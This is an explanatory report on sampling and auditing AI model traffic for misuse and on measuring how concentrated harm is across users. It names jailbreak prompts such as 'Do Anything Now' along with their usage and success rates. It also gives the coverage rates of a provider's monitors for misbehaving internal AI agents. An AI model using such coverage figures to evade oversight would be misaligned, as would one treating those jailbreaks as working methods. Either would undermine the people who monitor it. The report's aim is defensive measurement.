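# Random-sample auditing of AI model traffic when a few users cause most of the harm

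## Model traffic, accounts and the two aims of monitoring

Random-sample auditing of AI model traffic means randomly selecting some of the conversations that people have with an AI model and checking them for misuse. Misuse is any use that the provider's rules forbid, such as fraud, hacking, covert propaganda or help with building weapons. The provider is the company that runs the model and lets others use it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. Providers handle far more text than their staff could read. Anthropic wrote in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that its automated filters have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A provider therefore has to choose what to examine closely.

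A provider can select conversations for review at random, review those flagged by an automated filter, or examine accounts whose behaviour over time looks suspicious. Random selection can show how much misuse there is in total, including kinds that nobody thought to look for, which the other two methods cannot easily do. But if a small number of users cause most of the harm, random selection seems a poor use of reviewers' time, since nearly everything they read will be innocent.

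### What a provider sees

The record of a request to a model contains the user's prompt and the model's reply. When the model works as an agent, carrying out a task by running programs or searching the web, the record can also contain its tool calls, which are the commands it issued and the results that came back. Account data covers who registered the account, how they pay, and how much and when they use the model. OpenAI distinguishes the two kinds of data as "customer content" and "system data" in its developer documentation. By default, the company keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days on most use of its API, the interface that other firms' software uses to call the model. These logs can include prompts, replies and the outputs of classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless.

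Under zero data retention, OpenAI deletes an approved customer's prompts and replies once it has processed the request, so the sampling frame (the set of conversations a reviewer can sample from) is smaller than the total traffic. Automated checks still run on these requests, but the older checks judge each interaction separately. OpenAI wrote in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions or several coordinated accounts.

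Anthropic gave the same reason for requiring 30 days of retention starting with Claude Fable 5. Many customers in regulated industries objected, and in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* the company announced a compromise in which the logs can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of them, and any flags go to the customer's staff. OpenAI's counterpart, Private Safety Processing, sends OpenAI only the category and severity of each alert. Both designs can still detect patterns over time, but the provider's own staff may be unable to read a random sample of conversations from this traffic, so any estimate of misuse there depends on automated classification.

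Gaps can also arise by mistake. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million exchanges with about 50,000 outside contractors who rate its models' answers. The company's earlier risk assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that switched the filters off also stopped their flags from being logged, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company report of the same name. Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it later ran a newer classifier over them. The classifier flagged 62 transcripts that were not part of deliberate testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

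### Four units of counting

How much harm appears in this traffic depends on the unit counted. A query is one prompt with its reply. A conversation is one session between a user and a model, and may contain one query or hundreds. Sampling and review usually use the conversation as their unit. An account is the identity under which the provider records use. An actor is the person or group behind one or more accounts. A fraudster who opens five accounts and holds ten conversations in each is one actor, five accounts and fifty conversations.

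A single query often reveals very little. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a recruitment fraud aimed at job seekers in Eastern Europe. The operators pasted in clumsy English and asked Claude to rewrite it as a native speaker would. Millions of honest people ask for the same thing. The fraud becomes apparent from the series of messages, which include invented hiring managers and interview questions.

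Anthropic stated in its February 2026 risk report that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would probably need dozens of queries over weeks if not months. The company was unsure of this and said someone might get a usable plan from one session. If its expectation is right, monitors need to look for campaigns, in which someone pursues a single harmful purpose across many conversations or accounts. A reviewer who opens one conversation sees only a small piece of a campaign.

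One actor may use several accounts, and many actors may share one. A company that builds a product on a model typically sends all its users' requests through its own account, so the provider sees a single customer even though thousands of people may be using the product. Microsoft offers such companies a tool for spotting abusive end users, but the tool depends on the user information the companies send with each call, according to *Use Risks & Safety monitoring in Azure OpenAI Studio (preview)*.

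Theft widens the gap between an account and the actor using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists, suspected affiliates of the group ShinyHunters, who stole a victim's API keys (the passwords that let software call a model) and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The harmful traffic ran under a legitimate customer's name throughout. Anthropic's investigators therefore label their cyber cases by actor rather than by account, using numbers such as GTG-50014.

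### Measuring harm and catching those who cause it

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* gives two purposes for monitoring harmful traffic: to understand how prevalent particular harms are, and to identify sophisticated patterns of attack. The same hour of review seldom serves both purposes well.

To estimate how much harm there is, a provider needs a representative sample of conversations, but it does not need to find any particular offender. A sound estimate lets it tell whether misuse rose after the launch of a new model, or whether a new filter reduced it. To stop the people responsible, the provider wants a selection tilted as far as possible towards them. A list of the week's 10,000 most suspicious conversations may be excellent for this purpose. But the share of harmful conversations on that list is not a reliable estimate of the share in all traffic, because those conversations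 were chosen for looking suspicious.

Confusing the two aims of monitoring leads people to misread statistics. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, a figure that Gizmodo repeated in *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. The figure counts only the networks that investigators found, so it could grow because misuse grew or because investigators got better at finding it. Readers can't tell which from the number alone.

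### Three ways of choosing what to review

Uniform random sampling gives every conversation the same chance of selection, regardless of its content or user. Auditors can use it without knowing in advance what misuse looks like. Its weakness is that when misuse is rare, harmful conversations are also rare in the sample.

In classifier-triggered review, an automated classifier gives each conversation a risk score, which estimates how likely it is to be harmful. Reviewers then read the conversations that score above a threshold. This concentrates their time where harm is more likely, but they miss harmful conversations that the classifier fails to flag.

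Account-level detection judges an account by its behaviour over time. The evidence might be repeated attempts to get round a model's refusals, a sudden jump in activity, or many conversations that are mildly worrying individually but more serious together. This method needs the account's history, so it relies more on stored data than a filter that checks one query and then discards it.

### Measures of error

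Suppose a method flags some of a week's conversations as harmful. Every conversation falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are harmful and flagged, false positives (FP) are harmless but flagged, false negatives (FN) are harmful but not flagged, and true negatives (TN) are harmless and not flagged. The standard measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
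| Prevalence | Share of all conversations that are harmful | (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) |
| Recall | Share of harmful conversations that the method flags | TP / (TP + FN) |
| Precision | Share of flagged conversations that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless conversations that the method flags | FP / (FP + TN) |

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both involve false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, while the false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that are flagged. When harm is rare, there are so many harmless conversations that a method with a tiny false positive rate can still flag mostly harmless ones.

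Recall is the hardest of the four to measure in practice because it depends on the harmful conversations the method missed, which someone has to find in the unflagged traffic. It also depends on whether it is counted by conversation or by account. A method that flags one in ten of an offender's harmful conversations has a recall of 10% by conversation, but its recall by account can be much higher because a single confirmed case may be enough to close the account.

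Review capacity limits every monitoring method. It is the number of conversations that people or a reviewing model can examine in a given period. A classifier may flag more conversations than reviewers have time to check, and the unchecked flags don't help them identify harmful users.

### A worked example

An imaginary provider has 1 million accounts, which together hold 10 million conversations a week. One hundred of these accounts misuse the model, each in 50 conversations that week. That makes 5,000 harmful conversations, a prevalence of 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Counted by account, the prevalence is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The provider can review 10,000 conversations a week, which is 0.1% of its traffic.

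All these numbers are invented. Review capacity is twice the number of harmful conversations, so the reviewers would have time to read all of the harmful ones if they knew where to find them.

The example also simplifies by assuming that all harmful conversations are equally bad, that every account has a single owner, and that a reviewer who opens a harmful conversation will recognise it. The recruitment fraud and the stolen API key show how the last two assumptions can fail. Severity, the amount of harm a conversation leads to, is far greater for a break-in at an airline than for a spam message.

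### How providers layer their monitoring

Providers combine several methods, running fast automated checks on a large amount of traffic and passing progressively less of it to slower, more careful stages.

The first layer of monitoring runs in real time. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each for a particular kind of harm, and can add instructions to steer the model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. It also uses hashes, or digital fingerprints, to compare uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. User reports supplement these automated checks, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists much the same methods, plus blocklists and reasoning models.

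A second layer of monitoring looks for patterns. On its Azure cloud service, Microsoft uses the outputs of its content classifiers to score each customer. The score rises with the frequency and severity of harmful content and with signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to break the model's safeguards. Once these indicators appear, the system may sample that customer's prompts and replies for review. An AI model reviews the sample by default, and people step in when the model's confidence is too low. Because Microsoft draws the sample after suspicion has arisen, it can help confirm abuse by that customer but cannot show how common abuse is across the service.

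Anthropic uses hierarchical summarization for a similar purpose. A model summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together for signs of account-level trouble. The company developed this technique for harms that may look like violations only in aggregate, such as automated influence operations. A separate tool groups conversations into broad topics to measure how people use Claude, which is closer to the first aim than to the second.

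After OpenAI's systems flag an account or a conversation, trained staff review it together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). If they find an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI may extend its response from the account to the user by closing the user's other accounts and trying to prevent new ones.

Investigators are the last layer. Anthropic's threat intelligence team follows leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources to work out what an actor was doing and, where the evidence allows, who it was. It then bans the accounts involved. In its 2025 report, the company called this work a safety net for harms that its standard large-scale detection had missed. The published cases are poor evidence of ordinary misuse, since Anthropic picks the most notable and novel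 ones and does not present them as typical.

Developers use findings from the later layers to adjust the earlier ones. Anthropic uses its investigators' findings to improve its classifiers. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusals can become more cautious for users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

Few published figures show how much traffic each stage covers. The most detailed come from Anthropic's monitoring of its internal traffic, which is meant to catch misbehaving AI agents rather than customers who misuse them. One automated monitor read every output with extended reasoning from the company's common agent set-ups. Another covered 25% of consequential tool calls by common coding agents, 0.2% of other tool-using traffic and roughly 0.02% of the remainder, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. A further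 automated stage removed false positives, and about 50 cases a week reached a human reader.

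## What it means for harm to be concentrated

Directing review at a few accounts helps only if harm is concentrated, meaning that a small fraction of accounts, queries or actors is responsible for a large share of the total. A precise claim specifies the quantity and the units it is divided among, for example "the top 1% of accounts send half of all harmful queries". The Lorenz curve plots the cumulative share of harm against the cumulative share of units, ranked from most to least harmful, so it shows how much of the harm any top fraction of units accounts for. The Gini coefficient reduces the curve to one number, from 0 when all units account for equal harm to 1 when a single unit accounts for all of it.

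### Rare, skewed and heavy-tailed

Harm is rare when its prevalence is low, as at the imaginary provider described earlier, where 100 of 1 million accounts (0.01%) produce all of it. But each of those 100 accounts has exactly 50 harmful conversations, so the harm is spread evenly among them.

A quantity is skewed when most values are small and a few are much larger. If most offenders sent one or two harmful queries a week and a few sent ten, the counts would be skewed, but no handful of offenders would account for most of the queries.

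In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are common enough to make up much of the total. Human height is not distributed this way. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) calculates that if it were, and the average height of Americans stayed about the same, nearly 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

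### The Pareto tail

The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, or power law, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who used it to describe wealth. Above some minimum value x_min, the chance that a value X exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (x_min / x)^α

Doubling x divides this chance by 2^α, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. Many authors instead quote the exponent of the probability density, which equals α + 1. The figures below use α.

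Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that the variance of a power law is infinite when α is at most 2, and the mean is infinite when α is at most 1. Any real data set has a finite average, but when the mean is infinite, that average never settles down as data accumulate, because occasionally a new value is large enough to pull it up. Newman estimates that α is about 0.8, and so below 1, for the intensity of wars, measured by battle deaths relative to population. Even when the mean is finite, the largest value keeps growing with more data, roughly in proportion to n^(1/α) for n observations. With α = 1.16, ten times as much data makes the largest value about seven times as big.

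The share of the total held by the top fraction p follows in two steps. The value that only a fraction p of units exceed is x_min × p^(−1/α). If α is above 1, the units above any value x hold a share (x_min / x)^(α − 1) of the total. Putting the first expression in place of x gives

share of the top fraction p = p^(1 − 1/α)

For α = 1.16 the exponent is about 0.138. The top 20% then hold 0.2^0.138, or about 80%, and the top 1% hold 0.01^0.138, or about 53%. This is the "80/20 rule", and *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) notes that it holds exactly for only one value of the exponent. Other values give very different shares:

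| α | Variance | Share of top 20% | Share of top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | finite | 34% | 5% |
| 2 | infinite | 45% | 10% |
| 1.5 | infinite | 58% | 22% |
| 1.16 | infinite | 80% | 53% |
| 1.1 | infinite | 86% | 66% |

When α is 1 or less, the formula no longer applies. The total then depends on the largest few values, and the share of the top 1% approaches 100% as the data grow.

There is no reason to expect an 80/20 split in particular. *Formalization of the generalized Pareto principle and structural typicality of the 20/80-rule* (2026) examined six data sets that a power law could plausibly describe over their full range. All six were more unequal than 80/20, ranging from one where the top 15% held 85% of the total to one where the top 2.4% held nearly 98%.

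### Three kinds of concentration

The statement that a few users cause most of the harm conflates three claims, each of which can be true when the other two are false.

A few accounts may send most of the harmful queries. Suppose 20 fraudsters each send 500 scam messages from a single account, while 1,000 other people send one each. The 20 fraudsters send 10,000 of the 11,000 messages, or 91%. If every message does the same small amount of damage, no query matters more than another. Nobody has a second account, so linking accounts that belong to the same person would reveal nothing.

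Some queries may be far more harmful than others. Suppose 10,000 people each send one forbidden query from their only account. One query helps a poisoner kill several people, and the others cause annoyance at most. Nearly all the harm comes from that one query, but every account would have the same count of harmful queries.

A few actors may control many of the accounts. A propaganda group might open 2,000 accounts and use each to write one mildly misleading post. The accounts all send the same amount of traffic and the posts are equally harmful, so an investigator can see the concentration only by connecting the accounts to the group.

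Evidence for one of these claims does little to support another. A provider that finds that 1% of accounts send half of its flagged queries has not shown that those accounts do half the damage, since most of the flags may be for spam. Criminologists have met the same problem, so in *Crime count and crime harm in a post-socialist city*, Šimon and Jíchová (2022) measured the number of crimes on each stretch of street separately from their harm, using an index that weights crimes by seriousness. Both were less clustered in that city than the theory predicted.

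### Heavy users produce more of everything

Every service has some users who use it far more than others. Newman describes one day of AT&T call records in which 51 million customers received calls and one of them received 375,746. If use of an AI model is similarly uneven, the busiest accounts will have the most harmful conversations even when the share of their conversations that is harmful is no higher than average.

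Suppose the number of conversations per account follows a power law with α = 1.16, and one in 2,000 conversations is harmful on every account. The top 1% of accounts have 53% of all conversations, so they also have about 53% of the harmful ones. Closing those accounts would remove about half the harm, but also about half the legitimate use. A classifier's false positives are concentrated in busy accounts in the same way.

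Comparing rates as well as counts reveals this artefact. In this example, an account with five harmful conversations out of 10,000 has exactly the average rate, while an account with five out of 50 has 200 times that rate.

### Concentration by chance

When there are fewer harmful events than users, some users must have none, so harm looks more concentrated than it is. The effect grows as events become rarer. *More Places than Crimes* (Bernasco and Steenbeek, 2016) gives an example in which ten crimes are spread evenly over ten places, so the Gini coefficient is 0. If half the crimes are missing from the data, five places have one crime each and five have none. The Gini coefficient rises to 0.5, although no place has become more dangerous.

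They also cite a study of Minneapolis in which all 4,166 robbery calls came from 2.2% of the city's addresses. That looks extreme until one notices that 4,166 calls could have come from at most 3.6% of addresses. Their remedy is to compare the data with the most even spread that is possible. For c crimes in n places with an ordinary Gini coefficient G, the corrected version is

G′ = max(n/c, 1) × (G − 1) + 1

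In The Hague, this correction lowered the figure for assault from 0.86 to 0.72. The figure for break-ins was 0.73 and needed no correction, because there were more break-ins than street segments. Assault had looked more concentrated than break-ins only because it was rarer.

The correction is incomplete because random events are not usually spread as evenly as possible. Six rolls of a fair die will almost always repeat at least one face. *Is crime concentrated or are we simply using the wrong metrics?* (Prieto Curiel, 2019) simulated 10,000 populations in which everyone faced the same risk of crime. When crime was rare, the most victimised 10% of people suffered all of it. As crime became rarer, the ordinary Gini coefficient rose and the corrected one fell, so neither was reliable for comparing populations with different crime rates. According to *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration*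 (Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar, 2020), another common remedy, leaving out everyone with no events, still overstates concentration in most applications.

A claim that harm is concentrated needs a comparison with chance. An analyst can keep each account's number of conversations fixed, assign the observed number of harmful labels to conversations at random, and record the share that falls on the top 1% of accounts. Repeating this many times shows the range of shares that chance and differences in activity alone would produce. Only the excess over that range is evidence that some accounts are more prone to misuse.

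By this test, the imaginary provider's harm is concentrated. If its 1 million accounts were equally active and its 5,000 harmful conversations fell at random, about 4,988 accounts would have at least one, and about 12 would have two or more. The chance of any account having three would be only about 2%. Chance could not plausibly explain the 100 accounts with 50 each.

Harm in real data can be much less concentrated than it first appears. Chalfin and Kaplan (2020), in *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated*, studied 2,566 use-of-force complaints among 11,283 Chicago police officers over five years. The top 2% of officers accounted for 26.2% of the complaints. When the researchers assigned the complaints to officers at random, the top 2% still accounted for 18.3%. The complaints were therefore more concentrated than in the random assignment, but by much less than the raw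 figure suggested. The comparison also did not adjust for how much contact each officer had with the public.

Chalfin and Kaplan also examined how useful the remaining concentration would have been for prevention. Among officers hired between 2000 and 2007, they identified the 10% with the most force complaints early in their careers. Replacing them with officers from the middle of the range would have cut force complaints by only 6% over ten years. The top of a list compiled afterwards always includes people who were merely unlucky, and some later offenders have clean early records.

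### Fitting a power law

Researchers long identified power laws by looking for the straight line they form on a graph with logarithmic scales, but this method is unreliable. When Newman generated a million random numbers from a power law with α = 1.5, fitting a line to their histogram gave an estimate of 1.26. Maximum likelihood, which picks the α that makes the observed data most probable, gave a better estimate of 1.500. For n values above x_min, the maximum likelihood estimate is n divided by the sum of ln(x_i / x_min).

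An estimate of α does not show that a power law fits the data. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) describes a test for this. The analyst fits a power law and measures the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data, then generates a thousand or more artificial data sets from the fitted law, fits each one afresh, and measures its gap too. If no more than a tenth of the artificial sets fit as badly as the real data, the analyst rejects the power law. A further test compares the power law with other distributions, mainly the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, and the stretched exponential, which also has a long tail but eventually falls faster than any power law.

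Of 24 data sets that others had thought might follow power laws, 17 passed the first test, but only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, fit a power law clearly better than every rival distribution. With 100 observations or fewer, the first test could not reliably reject a power law even for data that came from another distribution. A provider with a few dozen confirmed cases of serious misuse would therefore have too little data to identify the shape of the tail.

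Stumpf and Porter argued more harshly, in *Critical Truths About Power Laws*, that most reported power laws lack statistical support. They also complained that many such studies explain little about the underlying system, according to Physics World's *Pondering the power law*. Belief in a power law can also be dangerous in practice. According to *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024), Pareto's belief that his law never changed suggested that trying to alter the distribution of wealth was pointless.

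Many decisions don't depend on the exact distribution. A provider can count what share of harmful queries its top 1% of accounts sent without fitting a statistical model, then compare that share with what would be expected by chance. The choice of distribution matters for estimating the likelihood of events larger than any in the data, because curves that agree over the observed range can differ enormously beyond it.

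### Why severity resists measurement

The concentration of harm is hard to measure even with a simple measure of severity and decades of public records, as data on terrorist attacks show. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch analysed 9,101 deadly attacks since 1968. The average death toll was 4.35 and the largest was 2,749, in New York on 11 September 2001. That one attack accounts for about 7% of all the deaths, and removing it would cut the standard deviation from 31.6 to about 13. The estimated tail exponent α was 1.38, which implies a finite mean but an infinite variance. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch rejected a log-normal distribution as an alternative, but Clauset, Shalizi and Newman could not rule it out when they compared it directly with a power law on data of the same size.

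In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) estimated how likely an attack as large as the one on New York on September 11, 2001 was between 1968 and 2007. They left that attack out and fitted several curves to the rest of the 13,274 deadly attacks in their data. The log-normal gave an 11% chance, the stretched exponential 19%, and the power law 30% or 35%, depending on where the tail began. The 90% confidence interval for the 35% estimate ran from 18% to 67%. An attack of that size was not extremely unlikely under any of the models, but the highest estimate is about three times the lowest.

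The calculation also assumes that the process behind the attacks stays the same. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) illustrates the risk of this assumption with American presidents. A forecaster in 1864 who relied only on the record would have expected no president to be assassinated in the next 40 years, but three were.

Providers also have difficulty measuring the severity of misuse because the harm occurs outside their platforms. A provider sees a request for a phishing email but usually not how many people the email deceived. If the model refuses or the police intervene, there may be no damage to measure even though the request was dangerous. The terrorism data have the same gap, since they contain only attacks that took place. Deaths, financial losses and political effects also have no common unit, a problem Clauset and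 Woodard avoided by counting only deaths.

Providers can instead grade queries by the harm they might plausibly cause, and both Microsoft and OpenAI use severity categories of some kind. These grades help reviewers decide what to read first, but they are a poor measure of how concentrated harm is. On a scale from 1 to 4, the worst query counts for only four times as much as the mildest, even though its consequences might be thousands of times greater.

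## Evidence on how misuse is spread across users and queries

No AI provider has published a full distribution of harmful queries across its users, or of the harm those queries led to. The evidence comes from studies of social media, public collections of chatbot conversations, a study of a social network for AI agents, and providers' reports on offenders they caught. The social media studies have the best measurements, because researchers could start with a known group of users and count what each one posted.

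### Fake news and toxic language on Twitter

*Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) matched Twitter accounts to American voter records to get a panel of 16,442 real people. A link counted as fake news if its publisher lacked the editorial standards of a news organisation, whatever the individual article said. About 0.1% of the panel, or around 16 people, shared nearly 80% of the fake news. Exposure was less concentrated, with 1% of the panel accounting for 80% of it.

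Sixteen people are too few to support a general claim well, but a larger study found much the same. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) followed 664,391 registered voters during the 2020 election. Of these, 2,107 (0.3%) shared 80% of the fake news. They apparently retweeted repeatedly by hand rather than using automation. Their posts reached 5.2% of the registered voters on the platform.

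If this sharing followed a Pareto distribution, α would be about 1.04 for the top 0.3% to account for 80% of the total, a heavier tail than the 80/20 rule implies. The comparison is rough because the formula assumes that everyone shared something, but most of the panel shared no fake news.

Both studies measured how concentrated the sharing was across accounts, but did not measure how much damage each link did. The heaviest sharers in the 2016 panel also tweeted far more overall than other people, which explains part of their share. The researchers drew their panels from voter records, which leaves out bots and foreign operators, so neither study covers state propaganda.

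Toxic language is spread more widely. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, collected 399 million tweets from 432,882 American accounts that other researchers had chosen at random. They scored the tweets with Google's Perspective API, a classifier that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. A score of 0.8 means roughly 80% of people would call the tweet toxic. A small fraction of users produced a disproportionate amount of the toxic content, but a "significant fraction" had posted at least one tweet scoring above 0.8. Habibi and colleagues graphed this distribution but gave no percentage for either group.

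The data probably underrepresent the worst offenders. The original sample had 498,901 accounts, and about 66,000 of them were no longer active when the researchers collected the tweets in early 2022. Any accounts Twitter had suspended by then would be among the missing. Twitter had also been removing toxic tweets throughout the period.

The findings on fake news and toxicity are compatible, since a few users can cause most of a harm while many others each cause a little. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 users post 100 toxic messages each, and another 300 post one each. The top 1% of users then write 77% of the toxic messages, but 31% of users have written at least one. Closing the ten most toxic accounts would remove most of the toxic messages but leave 300 of the 310 offenders.

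It is unclear how far these results apply to AI models. Someone who spreads fake news wants an audience, and has a reason to keep using the same account because its followers stay with it. An account with an AI provider builds up nothing comparable, and a person who misuses a model can often open a new account easily. So even if a few people cause most of the harm, a count of accounts may not show it.

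### Copied jailbreaks in public chat logs

The closest thing to a per-user count for a chatbot comes from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of about a million conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to the release of their conversations. Users needed no account, so the researchers estimated the number of users by counting IP addresses, and found 204,736.

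Some users tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Many of these were exact copies of texts circulating online. For the seven most prominent jailbreaks, Zhao and colleagues counted how many times each was used and by how many users, and checked how often a classifier flagged the model's reply as toxic. The averages in the fourth column are calculated from their counts.

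| Jailbreak prompt | Uses | Users | Uses per user | Replies flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 16% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 61% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71% |

The seven prompts were used 9,845 times in total, by at most 1,297 users, or 0.6% of all addresses. (The true number of users is lower if anyone tried more than one prompt.) These figures show that few people used these prompts, but not whether those people did all of the jailbreaking or how unevenly they used the prompts. The 211 users of Narotica might have pasted it about 18 times each, or one of them might have pasted it 3,000 times.

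The averages suggest repeated use. The average address in the collection had about five conversations, so Narotica's users were more active than average. Do Anything Now, the prompt that the most people tried, worked least often. Counting attempts would therefore rank users differently from counting the harmful replies they received.

The jailbreak prompts are also a small part of the flagged material. At least one of two classifiers flagged 10.46% of user messages, or roughly 276,000, and the jailbreak prompts could make up less than 4% of those. The labels are uncertain too, because both classifiers flagged only 3.73% of user messages. Most of the flagged material had little to do with crime. Of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged, 88.5% were in the sexual category.

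Other researchers could compute a fuller distribution from the same data, because the public release includes scrambled internet addresses that can be used to group many of the conversations by user. The grouping would be imperfect, since some addresses changed partway through a conversation and several people can share an address. The users are also unusual. A free service that requires no account attracts people who want anonymity, and the agreement to publish conversations probably deters anyone planning a serious crime.

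LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, comes mainly from a website where people compare models. Its conversations carry labels for the model and language but no user identifier, so it can't show whether a few people sent most of the harmful messages, though it can show whether a few texts account for many of them. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) examined 777,453 English conversations from the collection for harmful content and hostility towards the model, using OpenAI's moderation labels and its own list of hostile phrases.

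Of the flagged user turns, 37.4% exactly repeated an earlier flagged turn. Jailbreaks were the most repetitive, with only 2,199 distinct texts among 6,403 flags, so about two-thirds were repeats. One version of Do Anything Now appeared 191 times. A filter that recognises known texts could easily catch such repeats. But those 191 messages could have come from one persistent user or from 191 curious ones, and the two cases call for quite different responses.

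Zeng and colleagues also found that the rate of misuse depends heavily on who uses a model. The share of conversations flagged for harassment ranged from 0.54% for claude-1 to 7.21% for fastchat-t5-3b. Most of this variation was already present in users' first messages, which suggests that some models attract more hostile users. They warn against treating rates from this website as typical of ordinary use. The same caution applies to measures of concentration, because misuse will be spread differently on a service that attracts many casual rule-breakers than on one that attracts a few professionals.

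Zeng and colleagues' checks of the labels give another reason for caution. The phrase list and the harassment labels together flagged 3.0% of user turns, but after correcting for false positives, they estimated that only 0.9% involved real mistreatment of the model. Many of the false positives came from fiction, role-play and pasted text. Someone who writes crime novels with a chatbot could therefore collect many false flags and look like a persistent offender in a simple count.

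### Ten prolific authors on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network whose members are AI agents connected by their human owners. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected its posts and comments over 40 days in early 2026. They started from 44,376 posts labelled by human experts, then used a classifier to extend the labels to about 2.5 million items. The classifier put 688,418 of these, or 27.6%, in the toxic, manipulative or malicious categories. Ten of the 30,528 authors wrote 20.5% of the harmful items.

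Those ten authors were also extremely prolific. Zerhoudi and colleagues report how many harmful items each author wrote and what share of the author's output they made up. These figures imply that the ten wrote about 276,000 items in total, or 11% of the labelled data. If their output had been harmful at the average rate, they would have written about 11% of the harmful items. A little over half of their 20.5% share therefore comes from volume. The rest comes from a higher rate of harm, since 51% of their items were harmful.

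The share of items that were harmful varied widely between authors. The author with the most harmful items, 22,447, had a harmful share of 35%, not far above the site average. Another reached the top ten with a below-average share of 23.6%, while two others had shares of 94% and 99%. A provider that ranked accounts by the number of flagged items would treat all four alike, although suspending the below-average author would remove about three harmless items for every harmful one.

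Six of the ten had similar records, each with 13,000 to 17,000 harmful items and a harmful share between 63% and 66%. One owner running several agents might produce this pattern, in which case harm would be more concentrated by actor than the figures suggest. This is a guess, because the study counted authors rather than owners.

Both the labels and the setting differ greatly from ordinary chatbot misuse. Nearly two-thirds of the harmful items were in the manipulative category, which includes appeals to fear, love-bombing and anti-human rhetoric. Some accounts repeatedly posted near-identical text, so a single labelling mistake could recur thousands of times on one account. The agents also post on a schedule, so one agent can easily produce more than any human user could.

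### Severity among banned accounts

Evidence on whether some misuse is far more severe than the rest comes mainly from threat reports. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared each account's behaviour with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of ratings for the person's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact.

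Accounts used fairly similar numbers of techniques. The study recorded 13,873 observations, an average of 16.7 per account, and the median account used 16 techniques. If a few accounts had dominated, the average would have been well above the median. Accounts that used more techniques were only slightly more likely to have a high risk score, with a correlation of 0.27.

The most dangerous actor, a spying operation that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. It stood out because its operators had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack by itself. Guru and colleagues concluded that the highest-risk actors are not always the most prolific.

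The type of activity on an account was more informative than the amount. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network) had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues found no other technique that predicted a high score nearly as well.

Like other severity grades, the scores can't show how concentrated the harm was. They stop at 100, so the worst actor counts for only about twice the average. The study also treats each account as a separate actor and doesn't report how many harmful queries each one sent. Anthropic chose these 832 accounts from a larger number it had banned, because it knew enough about their activity to map it. That probably excluded people who tried something once and left little trace.

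The study found that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The gap between volume and effect is easier to see in influence operations, because their results appear in public. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic rated eight operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six according to how far an operation spreads beyond where it started. One was in category four, three in category three, three in category two and one in category one.

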